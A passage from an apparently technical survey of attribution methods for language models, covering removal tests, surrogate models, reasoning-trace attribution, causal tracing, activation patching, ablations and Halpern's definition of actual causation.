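The linear model is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the language model's behaviour on this one question. If the researchers could run every possible version of the context, a sentence's fitted weight would be the average effect of including it, with all combinations of the other sentences counting equally. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value. It keeps the null-player guarantee but not efficiency. If either of two sentences is enough to raise the predicted number by 1, each gets a weight of ½, whereas leave-one-out would give both zero.

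In practice, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used far fewer versions. In one example they ran 32 for a context of 98 sentences, and 32 equations cannot determine 98 weights. They therefore assumed sparsity, meaning that only a few sentences matter, and fitted the weights with LASSO, which penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. Tests on summaries and question answering give the assumption some support. Even in long contexts, usually only a handful of sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more when removed. But a heavier penalty would set more weights to zero, so a zero from this method is weaker evidence of idleness than a zero from actually removing the sentence.

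The researchers tested the method on two models and three datasets, using up to a thousand examples per dataset. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log probability fell. With 32 runs, the surrogate matched or beat leave-one-out, a gradient score, attention weights and semantic similarity. Attention weights came close to the surrogate on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the context, the method ranked them as the most influential source in more than 95% of cases.

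Others have tried to reduce the computation that leave-one-out requires. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses a smaller proxy model to select which sources to keep for further testing, which is faster but somewhat less accurate.

### Refining the units, and models that return only text

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced MExGen, a framework that varies the size of the units it scores. It scores sentences first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. It works with leave-one-out, with a linear surrogate fitted to versions that drop only a few units at a time, or with a local form of the Shapley value that limits coalitions to a unit's neighbours. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of units, not exponentially.

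The MExGen paper ranked units by score, deleted the highest-scoring ones up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the cumulative change in the output as the area under a curve. In seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, all three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP, a widely used Shapley approximation for text. With Llama-3-8B answering questions about short paragraphs, the areas were 56.4 for the surrogate, 57.0 for the local Shapley value and 54.9 for leave-one-out, against 38.5 for PartitionSHAP. The area for leave-one-out was never more than about 10% below that of the best version.

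Leave-one-out, the simplest method, came close to the methods that try combinations, at least on summaries and short passages. It may do worse on long documents. The models that Yuan and colleagues tested could usually still answer after losing one copy of a repeated fact, so leave-one-out would score most such copies near zero. The comparison also judges the methods by deleting inputs, and the methods are built to predict the effects of deletion.

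Many commercial services do not return probabilities. MExGen can work without them by having the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and measuring how similar that answer is to the original. This can change the results, since on one set of news summaries, the rankings from log probability had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with those from five text-only measures. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log probabilities where available. However, in a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought a text-only measure better explained how the model had written a summary and 35% preferred log probability, though participants could judge only how convincing an explanation looked.

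The researchers also asked models to rank the parts of a prompt by importance. On one summarization dataset, Granite-3.3-8B's rankings had an area of 9.5, half the 18.9 for leave-one-out. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 came closer to the removal methods on another dataset, with an area of 13.5 compared with their 13.5 to 14.1.

### Removing steps from a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and each step becomes input for the ones that follow. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) extends the removal test to these traces with a method called AttriCoT. The method splits the question and the output into units, usually a sentence or a step each. It then deletes the units one by one and records how the average log probability per token changes in every later unit, with the wording held fixed. One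 forward run gives the effects of one deletion on all later units, so S question units and T output units take S + T runs beyond the original.

The result is a table of scores for the effect of each unit on each later one. Suppose step 3 works out that 12 × 4 is 48, and step 4 uses the 48 to reach the final answer. Deleting step 3 hardly affects the final answer, because the 48 still appears in step 4. A method that scored only effects on the final answer might classify step 3 as idle. AttriCoT would show that step 4 became much less likely without step 3.

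Wei and colleagues describe the scores as coefficients of a linear causal model. The default version deletes one unit at a time. Without the optional penalty, its fit is exact and the coefficients are the leave-one-out scores. A second version adds an equal number of runs that each delete two random units.

The study covered four reasoning models and five datasets and again used the area under a deletion curve. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT's default version scored 3% to 19% higher than the better form of Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks each sentence and measures the shift in the model's whole distribution over next tokens. Prompting a model to rank the steps did much worse. For DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama, the areas were 231.0 for AttriCoT, 195.6 for Thought Anchors and 135.8 for the best prompted ranking. Deleting pairs as well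 raised AttriCoT's area only to 232.4. On logic puzzles, its advantage over Thought Anchors was smaller, and for one model it disappeared (291.7 against 292.4).

The scores also show that the question's units had the most influence on the first reasoning steps, lost influence as the reasoning went on, and regained some in the middle or later part, which suggests that the models returned to the question then. Wei and colleagues think the models were checking a tentative answer, but they have yet to test this.

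AttriCoT keeps the rest of the trace as written, so its scores apply only to that text. If the model had never written step 3, it might have reasoned differently afterward. To study that, researchers have to delete a step and let the model continue from there many times, which takes far more compute than forward runs on existing text.

### Averaging over a token instead of deleting it

Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical prompt, and the drop in the answer's probability may partly reflect that. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the position and treat the token there as unknown. For a prompt p and response r, the score of the token at position i is

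Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with token i unknown) ].

To compute the lower probability, they put every token of the vocabulary into position i, find the probability of the response each time, and take a weighted average. Each candidate's weight is its probability given the rest of the prompt, both before and after position i. Language models predict each token only from the tokens before it, so the researchers derive these weights with Bayes' rule. A positive score means that the actual token made the response more likely than the average candidate did, and a negative score means that it made the response less likely.

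This average avoids broken grammar but limits how high some scores can go. The actual token is one of the candidates, so if its weight is w, the averaged probability is at least w × P(r | p) and the score cannot exceed −log w. For a token that the rest of the prompt makes 99% certain, the maximum is about 0.01. Its score will be close to zero even if the response depends entirely on it.

Shilpika and colleagues distinguish such tokens from idle ones by computing the entropy of the candidates' weights, which measures how uncertain the model is about what belongs in the gap. When a token's score is near zero, low entropy means that the context implies the token, while high entropy means that the context leaves it open and its identity made little difference on average. They call the second kind noise tokens. In their tests, noise tokens were more common in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo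 than in recent ones.

The evidence so far is thin, covering seven prompts and eight models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters. But in one case, a negative score led to a better prompt. A small Llama model gave a muddled reply to a question about the Cassini space probe, in a prompt that began with the label "Passage". The second half of that word had a negative score, and the model's preferred replacement would have nearly spelled "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered clearly.

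### What a sampled answer would have been

Every removal test is meant to show what the output would have been without some input. If a model always picks its most likely token, one run on the altered prompt is enough. But chatbots usually draw each token at random from the model's probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can differ.

Suppose a model answers yes 30% of the time when its prompt includes a certain passage and 60% of the time when it does not. If the model answers yes on one occasion with the passage present, these percentages do not determine whether it would have answered yes without the passage. The program chooses an answer by generating a random number u between 0 and 1, and different rules for using u give the same percentages. If the program answers yes for u below 0.3 with the passage and for u below 0.6 without it, the u that produced this yes would also have produced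 a yes without the passage. But if the rule with the passage is the same and the program answers yes without it for u of 0.4 or more, that u would have produced a no.

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues against tying the answer to u, using an example with the same structure. In his view, the intended model is the set of probabilities, and the program that draws from them is an implementation detail. If that program takes its starting number from the clock, then what the model would have said to another prompt depends on when the program ran, which has nothing to do with the prompt. He proposes a "simple semantics", in which finding out what a model might have said to a different prompt means running it on that prompt. In the example, the model would then have said yes with a probability of 60%. Beckers proves that this follows from treating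 each token as a truly random draw that depends on all the text before it. Once the prompt differs, every later draw happens under different conditions, and the actual run carries no information about them.

Two earlier groups, Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues, replaced the model's sampling procedure in 2025 with one that records its random numbers and reuses them on the altered prompt. Their procedure satisfies counterfactual stability, a condition that lets the output change to a different one only if the new prompt multiplies that output's probability by a larger factor than the original output's. The condition is useful for comparing several models with fewer samples, but it favours outputs that stay the same. Beckers gives the example of a model that picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal chances whatever the prompt. If it picked 1, the stability condition implies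 that it would certainly have picked 1 under any other prompt, whereas the simple semantics gives each number one chance in a thousand.

For attribution, Beckers has the better case. Someone looking for the input behind an answer wants to find the changes that would have altered it, and a rule that favours the same answer makes those changes harder to find. His view also gives the fixed-answer method an exact meaning, because the probability of the original answer after a removal is the chance that the model would have given that answer anyway. But the analyst gets only this probability, and can't say whether the answer would have changed on that particular occasion.

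Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) showed in *llmSHAP* that the Shapley value loses its efficiency guarantee if the model generates a new answer each time a coalition comes up. The sum of the scores both adds and subtracts the value of each partial coalition, and the values from two different answers do not cancel. The null-player guarantee then gives an input a score of zero only if the measured outputs never change when it joins a coalition. With random answers, even an input the model never reads may appear to change the output.

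The researchers' remedy is to store the first answer for each coalition and reuse it. This restores efficiency, but only for the stored answers. An unread input can still get a nonzero score, because the coalitions with and without it have separate draws. They add that stored answers may make a model look less random than it is. Averaging many draws for each coalition reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Scoring the log probability of a fixed answer avoids the problem, because computing it involves no draw.

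## Causal tracing and activation patching: tests inside the model

Removal tests use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they give the same scores to any two models whose outputs always match, such as the bank that checks gender first and the bank that checks credit first. Telling such models apart requires examining the steps in between, as the internal intervention test does.

Neural networks are unusually well suited to such experiments. A medical researcher who suspects that a protein causes a disease has to worry about unmeasured causes, and can seldom change the protein without disturbing something else. Inside a network, every value can be measured, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, work with a graph that contains every step of the computation. An experimenter can overwrite any value exactly, leave the others as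 they are and recompute whatever follows. If the output changes, overwriting that value caused the change, and no hidden common cause can explain it. Swapping in a whole stored state also involves no learning, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, so no approximate second model can add errors. The difficulties lie in choosing the replacement value and interpreting the measured effect.

### Causal tracing

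Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find where a language model recalls a fact. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on the prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The researchers store its state at every token position after every layer.
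2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. The model loses information about the subject and will probably answer incorrectly.
3. In the restored run, the model starts from the same noisy vectors, but at one position and one layer the researchers put the clean state back. Everything after that point runs without further interference.

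Let P(o) be the probability of the correct answer o in the clean run, P\*(o) its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(o; h) its probability when the state h is clean again. Then

total effect = P(o) − P\*(o),

indirect effect of h = P\*(o; h) − P\*(o).

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.462, that state's indirect effect would be 0.461, half the total.

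Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over a thousand facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of them. When the researchers restored MLP and attention outputs separately at that token, the effects peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention layers. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model look up facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token.

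Causal tracing gives every state before the subject a score of exactly zero, because noise in a later token cannot affect an earlier state. Parts that respond only to "is in downtown" also score close to zero, even though a city name would not be the expected next word without that phrase.

### Patching from a matched prompt

Many researchers now use a second prompt instead of noise and call the method activation patching. In an example from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The researcher stores a component's value from the clean prompt, runs the model on the corrupted prompt and writes the stored value in at the same place. The usual output metric is the logit difference LD, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and the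 score is the share of it that the patch restores:

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and −2 after the patch, the score is 2/8, or 0.25. A score of 1 means the patch restored the clean result completely. A negative score means the clean value pushed the model further towards "Rome".

A component scores zero if nothing downstream uses its output. It also scores zero if it has the same value on both prompts, because the patch then replaces that value with itself, even though the model may need the component to produce its answer.

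### How the prompt pair filters out shared background

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The model scored the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference was 3.56 logits. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and a group called name mover heads copies the remaining name to the output.

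To write "Mary", a model has to detect that a name should come next and work out which name. A toy model could have one component for each job. The first adds 6 to the logit of every name when a name should come next. The second adds 2 to the logit of the name that occurs once and subtracts 2 from the logit of the repeated name. On the sentence above, these effects add up to 8 for Mary and 4 for John.

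If the corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", Mary gets 4 and John gets 8. The next word should still be a name, so the first component has the same value as in the clean run and patching it changes nothing. Patching the second component restores the clean result. If the corrupted prompt is instead an unrelated sentence, such as "The roads in the north were icy and very", neither component adds anything and both names get 0. Patching the first component then raises Mary and John to 6 each, while patching the second gives Mary 2 and John −2.

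| Component | Other name repeated, either metric | Unrelated sentence, logit of "Mary" | Unrelated sentence, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers that a name is due | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Works out which name | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Changing which name is repeated therefore excludes the first component as shared background. Changing the whole sentence includes it again if the output metric is the logit of "Mary", but not if the metric is the logit difference, because the component raises both names equally. Zhang and Nanda consider this exclusion an advantage, since we learn little about how the model chooses between two names from a head that raises every name. But explaining why the model wrote a name at all requires the unrelated sentence and the logit of "Mary".

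Between these extremes, the researcher can vary one property at a time, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives several examples. Swapping the names to get "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to" changes the answer from Mary to John, but the answer is still the first name in the sentence. Patching therefore finds the parts that carry the name and misses those that carry only its position. With three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the shop, Carol gave a drink to", no name occurs twice, so patching also finds the parts that detect repetition. The component that registers that the grammar calls for a name still scores zero, because both prompts call for one. For "The Colosseum is in", the paper suggests an Italian version of the prompt to find where the model stores the language, and "The Louvre is in" to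 find where it deals with the landmark.

Activation patching can miss even the components that write the answer, depending on which words in the prompt are changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the repeated name, patching detected at most one of the three name mover heads, whether they measured probability or logit difference. When they corrupted the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three. A low patching score is therefore weak evidence that a component is idle until the researcher has tried other prompt pairs.

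The corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task", according to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026). That study of multiple-choice questions used two kinds, one with a different letter on the right option and one with different content in that option. The prompt pair has the same role as the baseline in Integrated Gradients and raises the same problem.

### Zero, mean and other ablations

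Ablation needs only one prompt. The researcher runs the model on it and overwrites a component with a value meant to carry no information. There are several candidates for that value:

- **Zero ablation** sets the component's output to zero.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to the component's average over a reference set of prompts.
- **Resample ablation** uses the component's value on another prompt, drawn at random.
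- **Optimal ablation**, from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), uses a constant chosen to disturb the model as little as possible.

Suppose a head adds 5 to some number on every prompt, and a later layer works only when that 5 is present. The head carries no information about the prompt, but zero ablation would damage the output and give the head a high score. Mean ablation would replace 5 with 5 and give it a score of zero. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and suspected that this kind of dependence on a constant was the cause. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which cuts a model down to the parts one task needs, reports that zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

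Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set, so the choice of set determines which information is removed, just as the choice of prompt pair determines which information is tested in patching. For the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Every original sentence repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved that information.

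Overwriting a component can also put the model into a state that no real text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for patches to single coordinates with a simple example. If a model's activations for one kind of input all lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. The three common methods they tested on real models also produced states that differed from natural ones. They call such a difference harmless if it does not affect later layers and pernicious if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs leave unused. Whether the difference undermines an experiment depends on the claim being tested, so a state outside the normal range does not by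 itself invalidate the result. Patching only part of an activation vector is particularly risky in this way, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed for dormant directions.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Causal tracing writes clean values into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. They call the reverse, writing corrupted values into a clean run, noising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and the two tests can give opposite results.

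Suppose components A and B both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the output is A × B, the same form as the bank's rule. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run leaves the output at 0, so denoising gives A a score of zero. Corrupting A alone in the clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so noising attributes the full effect to A. If the output is max(A, B), the results are reversed. Restoring A alone brings the output back to 1, but corrupting A alone does nothing because B still equals 1. Noising is leave-one-out applied to components, so it also misses redundant ones. It also understates the effect of a head if a backup takes over when that head is corrupted.

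Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived the gap between the two directions. Let Y(r, m) be the output metric when the rest of the model runs on prompt r and the component takes its value from prompt m. Then

noising effect − denoising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted).

They call the right-hand side the interaction, because it measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. It is 1 for A × B and −1 for max(A, B). It is zero when the component's effect and the effect of everything that bypasses it add up. Otherwise, its maximum size grows with the distance between the component's two values, the distance between the bypass's two values, and the curvature of the function that maps them to the output.

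Prompts that differ more should therefore make the two directions disagree more, and in GPT-2 small they did. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads by each effect and compared the rankings. For sentences that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. For the Mary and John task, it was 0.919 when they swapped the names and 0.509 when they used three random names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with random names was only 0.15. Changing a whole sentence may bring the background back into the measured effect, but it makes a single component's score harder to interpret.

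Because components interact, scores for single components also do not predict the effect of patching many at once. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found did. Researchers who test their methods on small transformers compiled from known programs may miss the problem, since the interaction was negligible throughout 99 of the 129 such programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked.

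### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes a component's value for everything downstream, whereas path patching changes it only for one chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate attention heads that affect the output directly from those that act through other heads.

Take a model with two layers, each of which adds its result to a running total. The first layer doubles its input and the second triples whatever total it reads. With an input of 1, the first layer adds 2, the second reads 3 and adds 9, and the output is 12. Suppose the first layer would have produced 0 on the other prompt. There are three ways to patch in that 0:

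| Where the 0 goes | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 4 | 8 |
| Only to the second layer | 6 | 6 |
| Only to the final total | 10 | 2 |

Three quarters of the first layer's effect passes through the second layer. The two drops sum to 8 because both layers are linear. In a real network, the drops usually would not add up this way.

Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards from the output. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found three name mover heads and two heads that lowered the score of the right answer. They then patched the paths into the name movers and found four earlier heads that reduce the name movers' attention to certain tokens.

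Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of paths and used it to test whole explanations. The researcher states which paths matter, feeds all the others a different text and measures how much the model's loss changes. The share explained is 1 minus the ratio of that change to the change when all paths get the different text. The team tested a familiar account of how transformers repeat text. If "Nathan" has occurred earlier in a passage, for example, a model that reads "N" will predict "athan". According to the account, one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses that mark to find the earlier occurrence and copy the token that followed it. In a small two-layer model, this explained only 28.2% of the effect of the copying heads, so an explanation can name real causes and still leave out most of the effect. Adding paths through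 the other first-layer heads raised the share to 48.6%.

### How results shift with the corruption and the metric

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement, in which a researcher swaps the key words for similar ones. Using 145 pairs of factual prompts, they repeated the search for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while replacement produced a peak that was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacement gave sharper results than noise.

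Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise damages parts of the model unrelated to the missing information. On ordinary sentences of the Mary and John type, the name movers gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. With replacement, they attended as usual to the new correct name. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the four heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference under replacement but only 0.49 of it under noise. They call this evidence tentative and recommend replacement where a suitable substitute exists.

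Part of the original peak also came from patching several layers at once. In the setting Meng and colleagues used, restoring a window of 3, 5 or 10 adjacent layers gave a peak 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. This result measures the combined effect of the window, so it does not show that any one layer in it holds the fact.

Measuring a patch's effect by probability can hide components that work against the answer. In the Mary and John experiments, the corrupted run gave the original answer a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its score was more than two standard deviations from the average, which for a negative head meant below −0.027. One of the two heads known to oppose the right answer scored −0.022, so they missed it. They detected both heads when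 they used the logit difference, which has no such floor.

The logit difference can also mislead when a patch simply breaks the model. The model's predictions become more uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and can look like a partial recovery of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. They also compute several metrics for each experiment and trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

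### Does the traced location show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their account of where a model stores facts by editing those facts. Their method, ROME, alters the weights of one MLP layer so that the model outputs, for instance, that the Space Needle is in Paris. They chose a middle layer because of the tracing results, and the edits worked well. Many researchers took such successes as confirmation that the edited layer had stored the fact.

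Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing predicts where a fact can be edited. For 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and how well the editing method ROME could overwrite the fact at each one. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success. The tracing effect explained 1.6% on its own and added 0.1 percentage points to what the layer explained. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13).

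The result held for other editing methods and for tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing or strengthening a known fact, where the layer explained much less. A ceiling effect therefore seems unlikely to explain it, even though ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer except the last and left tracing little to predict. Tracing never added more than 3.2 points, and it added the most when the editing task used the same noisy subject as tracing does.

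In Hase and colleagues' view, tracing shows where a model's states carry a fact during a run, while editing depends on where a change to the weights would best alter the output, and an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, which fits the wide range of layers where edits succeed.

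*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a case in which the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations worked as well as retraining the full model, so a successful edit is little evidence that the researcher has found the right place. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localisation, but proposes editing the layers that look a fact up rather than the later parts that extract the answer. Its hypothesis is that editing the later parts would leave the knowledge inside the model, where an adversary could recover it by another route.

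The connection between tracing and editing also varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two across layers in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. Correlating whole layer profiles is an easier test than predicting editing success for each fact.

The location that tracing identifies may depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt introduced the city. These are only a few examples, but a stored fact should not change location when the prompt is reworded. The shifts are easier to understand if tracing describes how the model arrived at one answer to one prompt, rather than where it stores the fact.

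Researchers could test attribution methods better if they knew in advance where a model had stored a piece of knowledge. According to *LACUNA* (2026), using one attribution method to check another is circular because it measures only whether the two agree. LACUNA instead fixes the storage location before the model sees the data, so researchers can check methods for finding and removing knowledge against a known location.

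### From a patching score to a causal claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. An associational claim is that a component's activity correlates with a behaviour. An interventional claim is that changing the component changes the behaviour on average over a set of prompts. A counterfactual claim is that changing the component would have changed the output for a particular input. They place patching on the interventional level. A patch that shifts the output shows that the component can control the behaviour. It does not show that the behaviour needed the component, or that no other set of components would have worked as well, so a researcher who finds a circuit this way should not present it as the only one.

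The line between the second and third levels is less sharp for a neural network than for a patient, who can't be both treated and untreated at the same moment. A network can run the same prompt twice, once with a component replaced, and its logits are deterministic. The run with the replacement is therefore the counterfactual for that prompt and replacement value. Joshi and colleagues allow for this in an example where an experiment on a single run supports the conclusion that the intervention would have caused the model to refuse. Their objection still holds for claims of necessity that don't specify the replacement value or what stays fixed while later components respond. A single run also can't rule out other routes to the same answer.

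Claims about a model's general behaviour must also specify a set of prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a patching score as an average over a stated population of prompt pairs and, when an experiment samples components, over the distribution they are drawn from. A score of 0.8 on one set of templates therefore gives no evidence about text outside that set.

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. In their typical example for patching, an experiment shows an average effect and researchers then write that a component "encodes" something. The count depends on how they assigned verbs to levels, and they acknowledge that some of these verbs may just be a habit of the field.

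## Actual causation: membership of a minimal set as the test

A patching score depends on what the experimenter holds fixed while the change takes effect. Philosophers who study the causes of particular events faced the same difficulty long before neural networks, and many responded by looking at sets of conditions. On this view, a cause must belong to a set of conditions that together account for the outcome but would not if any one of them were removed. It need not produce the outcome alone.

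J. L. Mackie explained the idea in 1965 with a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit. Mackie called a factor like the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

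Henry Kyburg published an example in the same year that shows why the set must be minimal. Someone hexes a sample of table salt with a dissolving spell, puts it in water and watches it dissolve. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so if any true generalisation that covers the case could serve as an explanation, the hex would be part of it. But unhexed salt dissolves too, so the salt and the water are enough, and no minimal set contains the hex.

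The best argument for the minimal-set test is that it excludes idle inputs by definition, because removing one leaves a smaller set that has the same effect. Most attribution methods instead give an idle input a small score and leave the analyst to choose a cutoff. The minimal-set test also keeps redundant inputs, which the but-for test misses. The output changes only when all of them change, so each belongs to the minimal set.

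### Halpern's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned these ideas into a formal definition, which has gone through several versions. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use the modified version, which Halpern introduced in 2015. It starts from a causal model M, which lists variables and gives an equation for the value of each one. A context u sets the background conditions that the model does not explain, and together M and u determine every value. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that the statement φ is true in that model and context, and [X ← x′] means that an intervention sets X to x′. The values X = x are an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

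- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. Both the cause and the outcome really happened.
- **AC2.** There are a set W of other variables, whose actual values are w, and a different setting x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. Changing X while holding W at its actual values would have prevented the outcome.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

X can be one variable or several, and W can be empty. With W empty, AC2 is the but-for test.

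Chockler and Halpern illustrate a joint cause with two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. If one match is enough to burn the forest down, changing what only one arsonist did makes no difference, even with the other's match held fixed, because the other match still burns it down. Only the two matches together satisfy AC2, so the pair is the cause and each match is part of it. If burning the forest down takes both matches, each match is a cause by itself.

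*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) analysed classifiers with an earlier version of the definition, which let W take values it did not actually have. One example is a classifier that outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. When all three inputs are 1, the earlier version counts each input as a cause by itself, including x₂, because the output would depend on x₂ if x₃ were 0. Under the modified version, x₁ is a cause by itself, but x₂ and x₃ are a cause only as a pair, since the sum is still 0.5 if just one of them changes to 0. Both versions count all three inputs as contributors, but only the modified one shows that the output did not depend on x₂ or x₃ alone.

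### Alice's rejection, with and without the credit check

Under the bare rule, f = male × good credit, Alice gets the loan only if both her inputs change. Neither input affects the other, so holding one fixed while changing the other gives the same result as changing the other alone. The pair is therefore the only actual cause, as with the two arsonists.

Urbaniak and colleagues describe the bank's procedure in more detail:

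check = male
failed check = check and bad credit
loan = male and not failed check

These equations give the same decision as the bare rule for every applicant. They also include a variable for failing a credit check, which Alice never did. The definition lets an analyst hold that variable at its actual value.

| What changes | What the analyst holds fixed | Failed a credit check? | Loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
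| Gender, to male | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Gender, to male | Failed check = no | No | Yes |
| Credit, to good | Nothing | No | No |
| Credit, to good | Failed check = no | No | No |

Gender is now an actual cause by itself. The pair is no longer a cause, because gender alone satisfies AC2. Credit is neither a cause nor part of one, because every change that gets Alice the loan under these equations changes her gender or the decision itself.

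Under the same equations, credit is the cause for a man with bad credit, and gender is not. The equations also distinguish the two banks, which no removal test could do. The bank that checks credit first lends to applicants who have good credit and have not failed a gender check. Alice never fails a gender check there, and with that fact held fixed, good credit would have gotten her the loan, so her credit is the cause and her gender is not.

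One objection to the second row of the table is that it describes a man with bad credit who did not fail a credit check. The first bank's procedure never produces such a person, so the analyst is drawing a conclusion about Alice from an applicant who cannot exist. Supporters of the definition can reply that they use the row to separate the direct effect of gender on the decision from its effect through the credit check, which played no part in Alice's rejection. They don't use it to predict what would happen to an applicant. Urbaniak and colleagues add an argument that does not rely on hypothetical applicants. If we trace the procedure on Alice's inputs, credit can affect the decision only through a failed check, which never occurred.

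### Minimal sufficient and minimal contrastive sets

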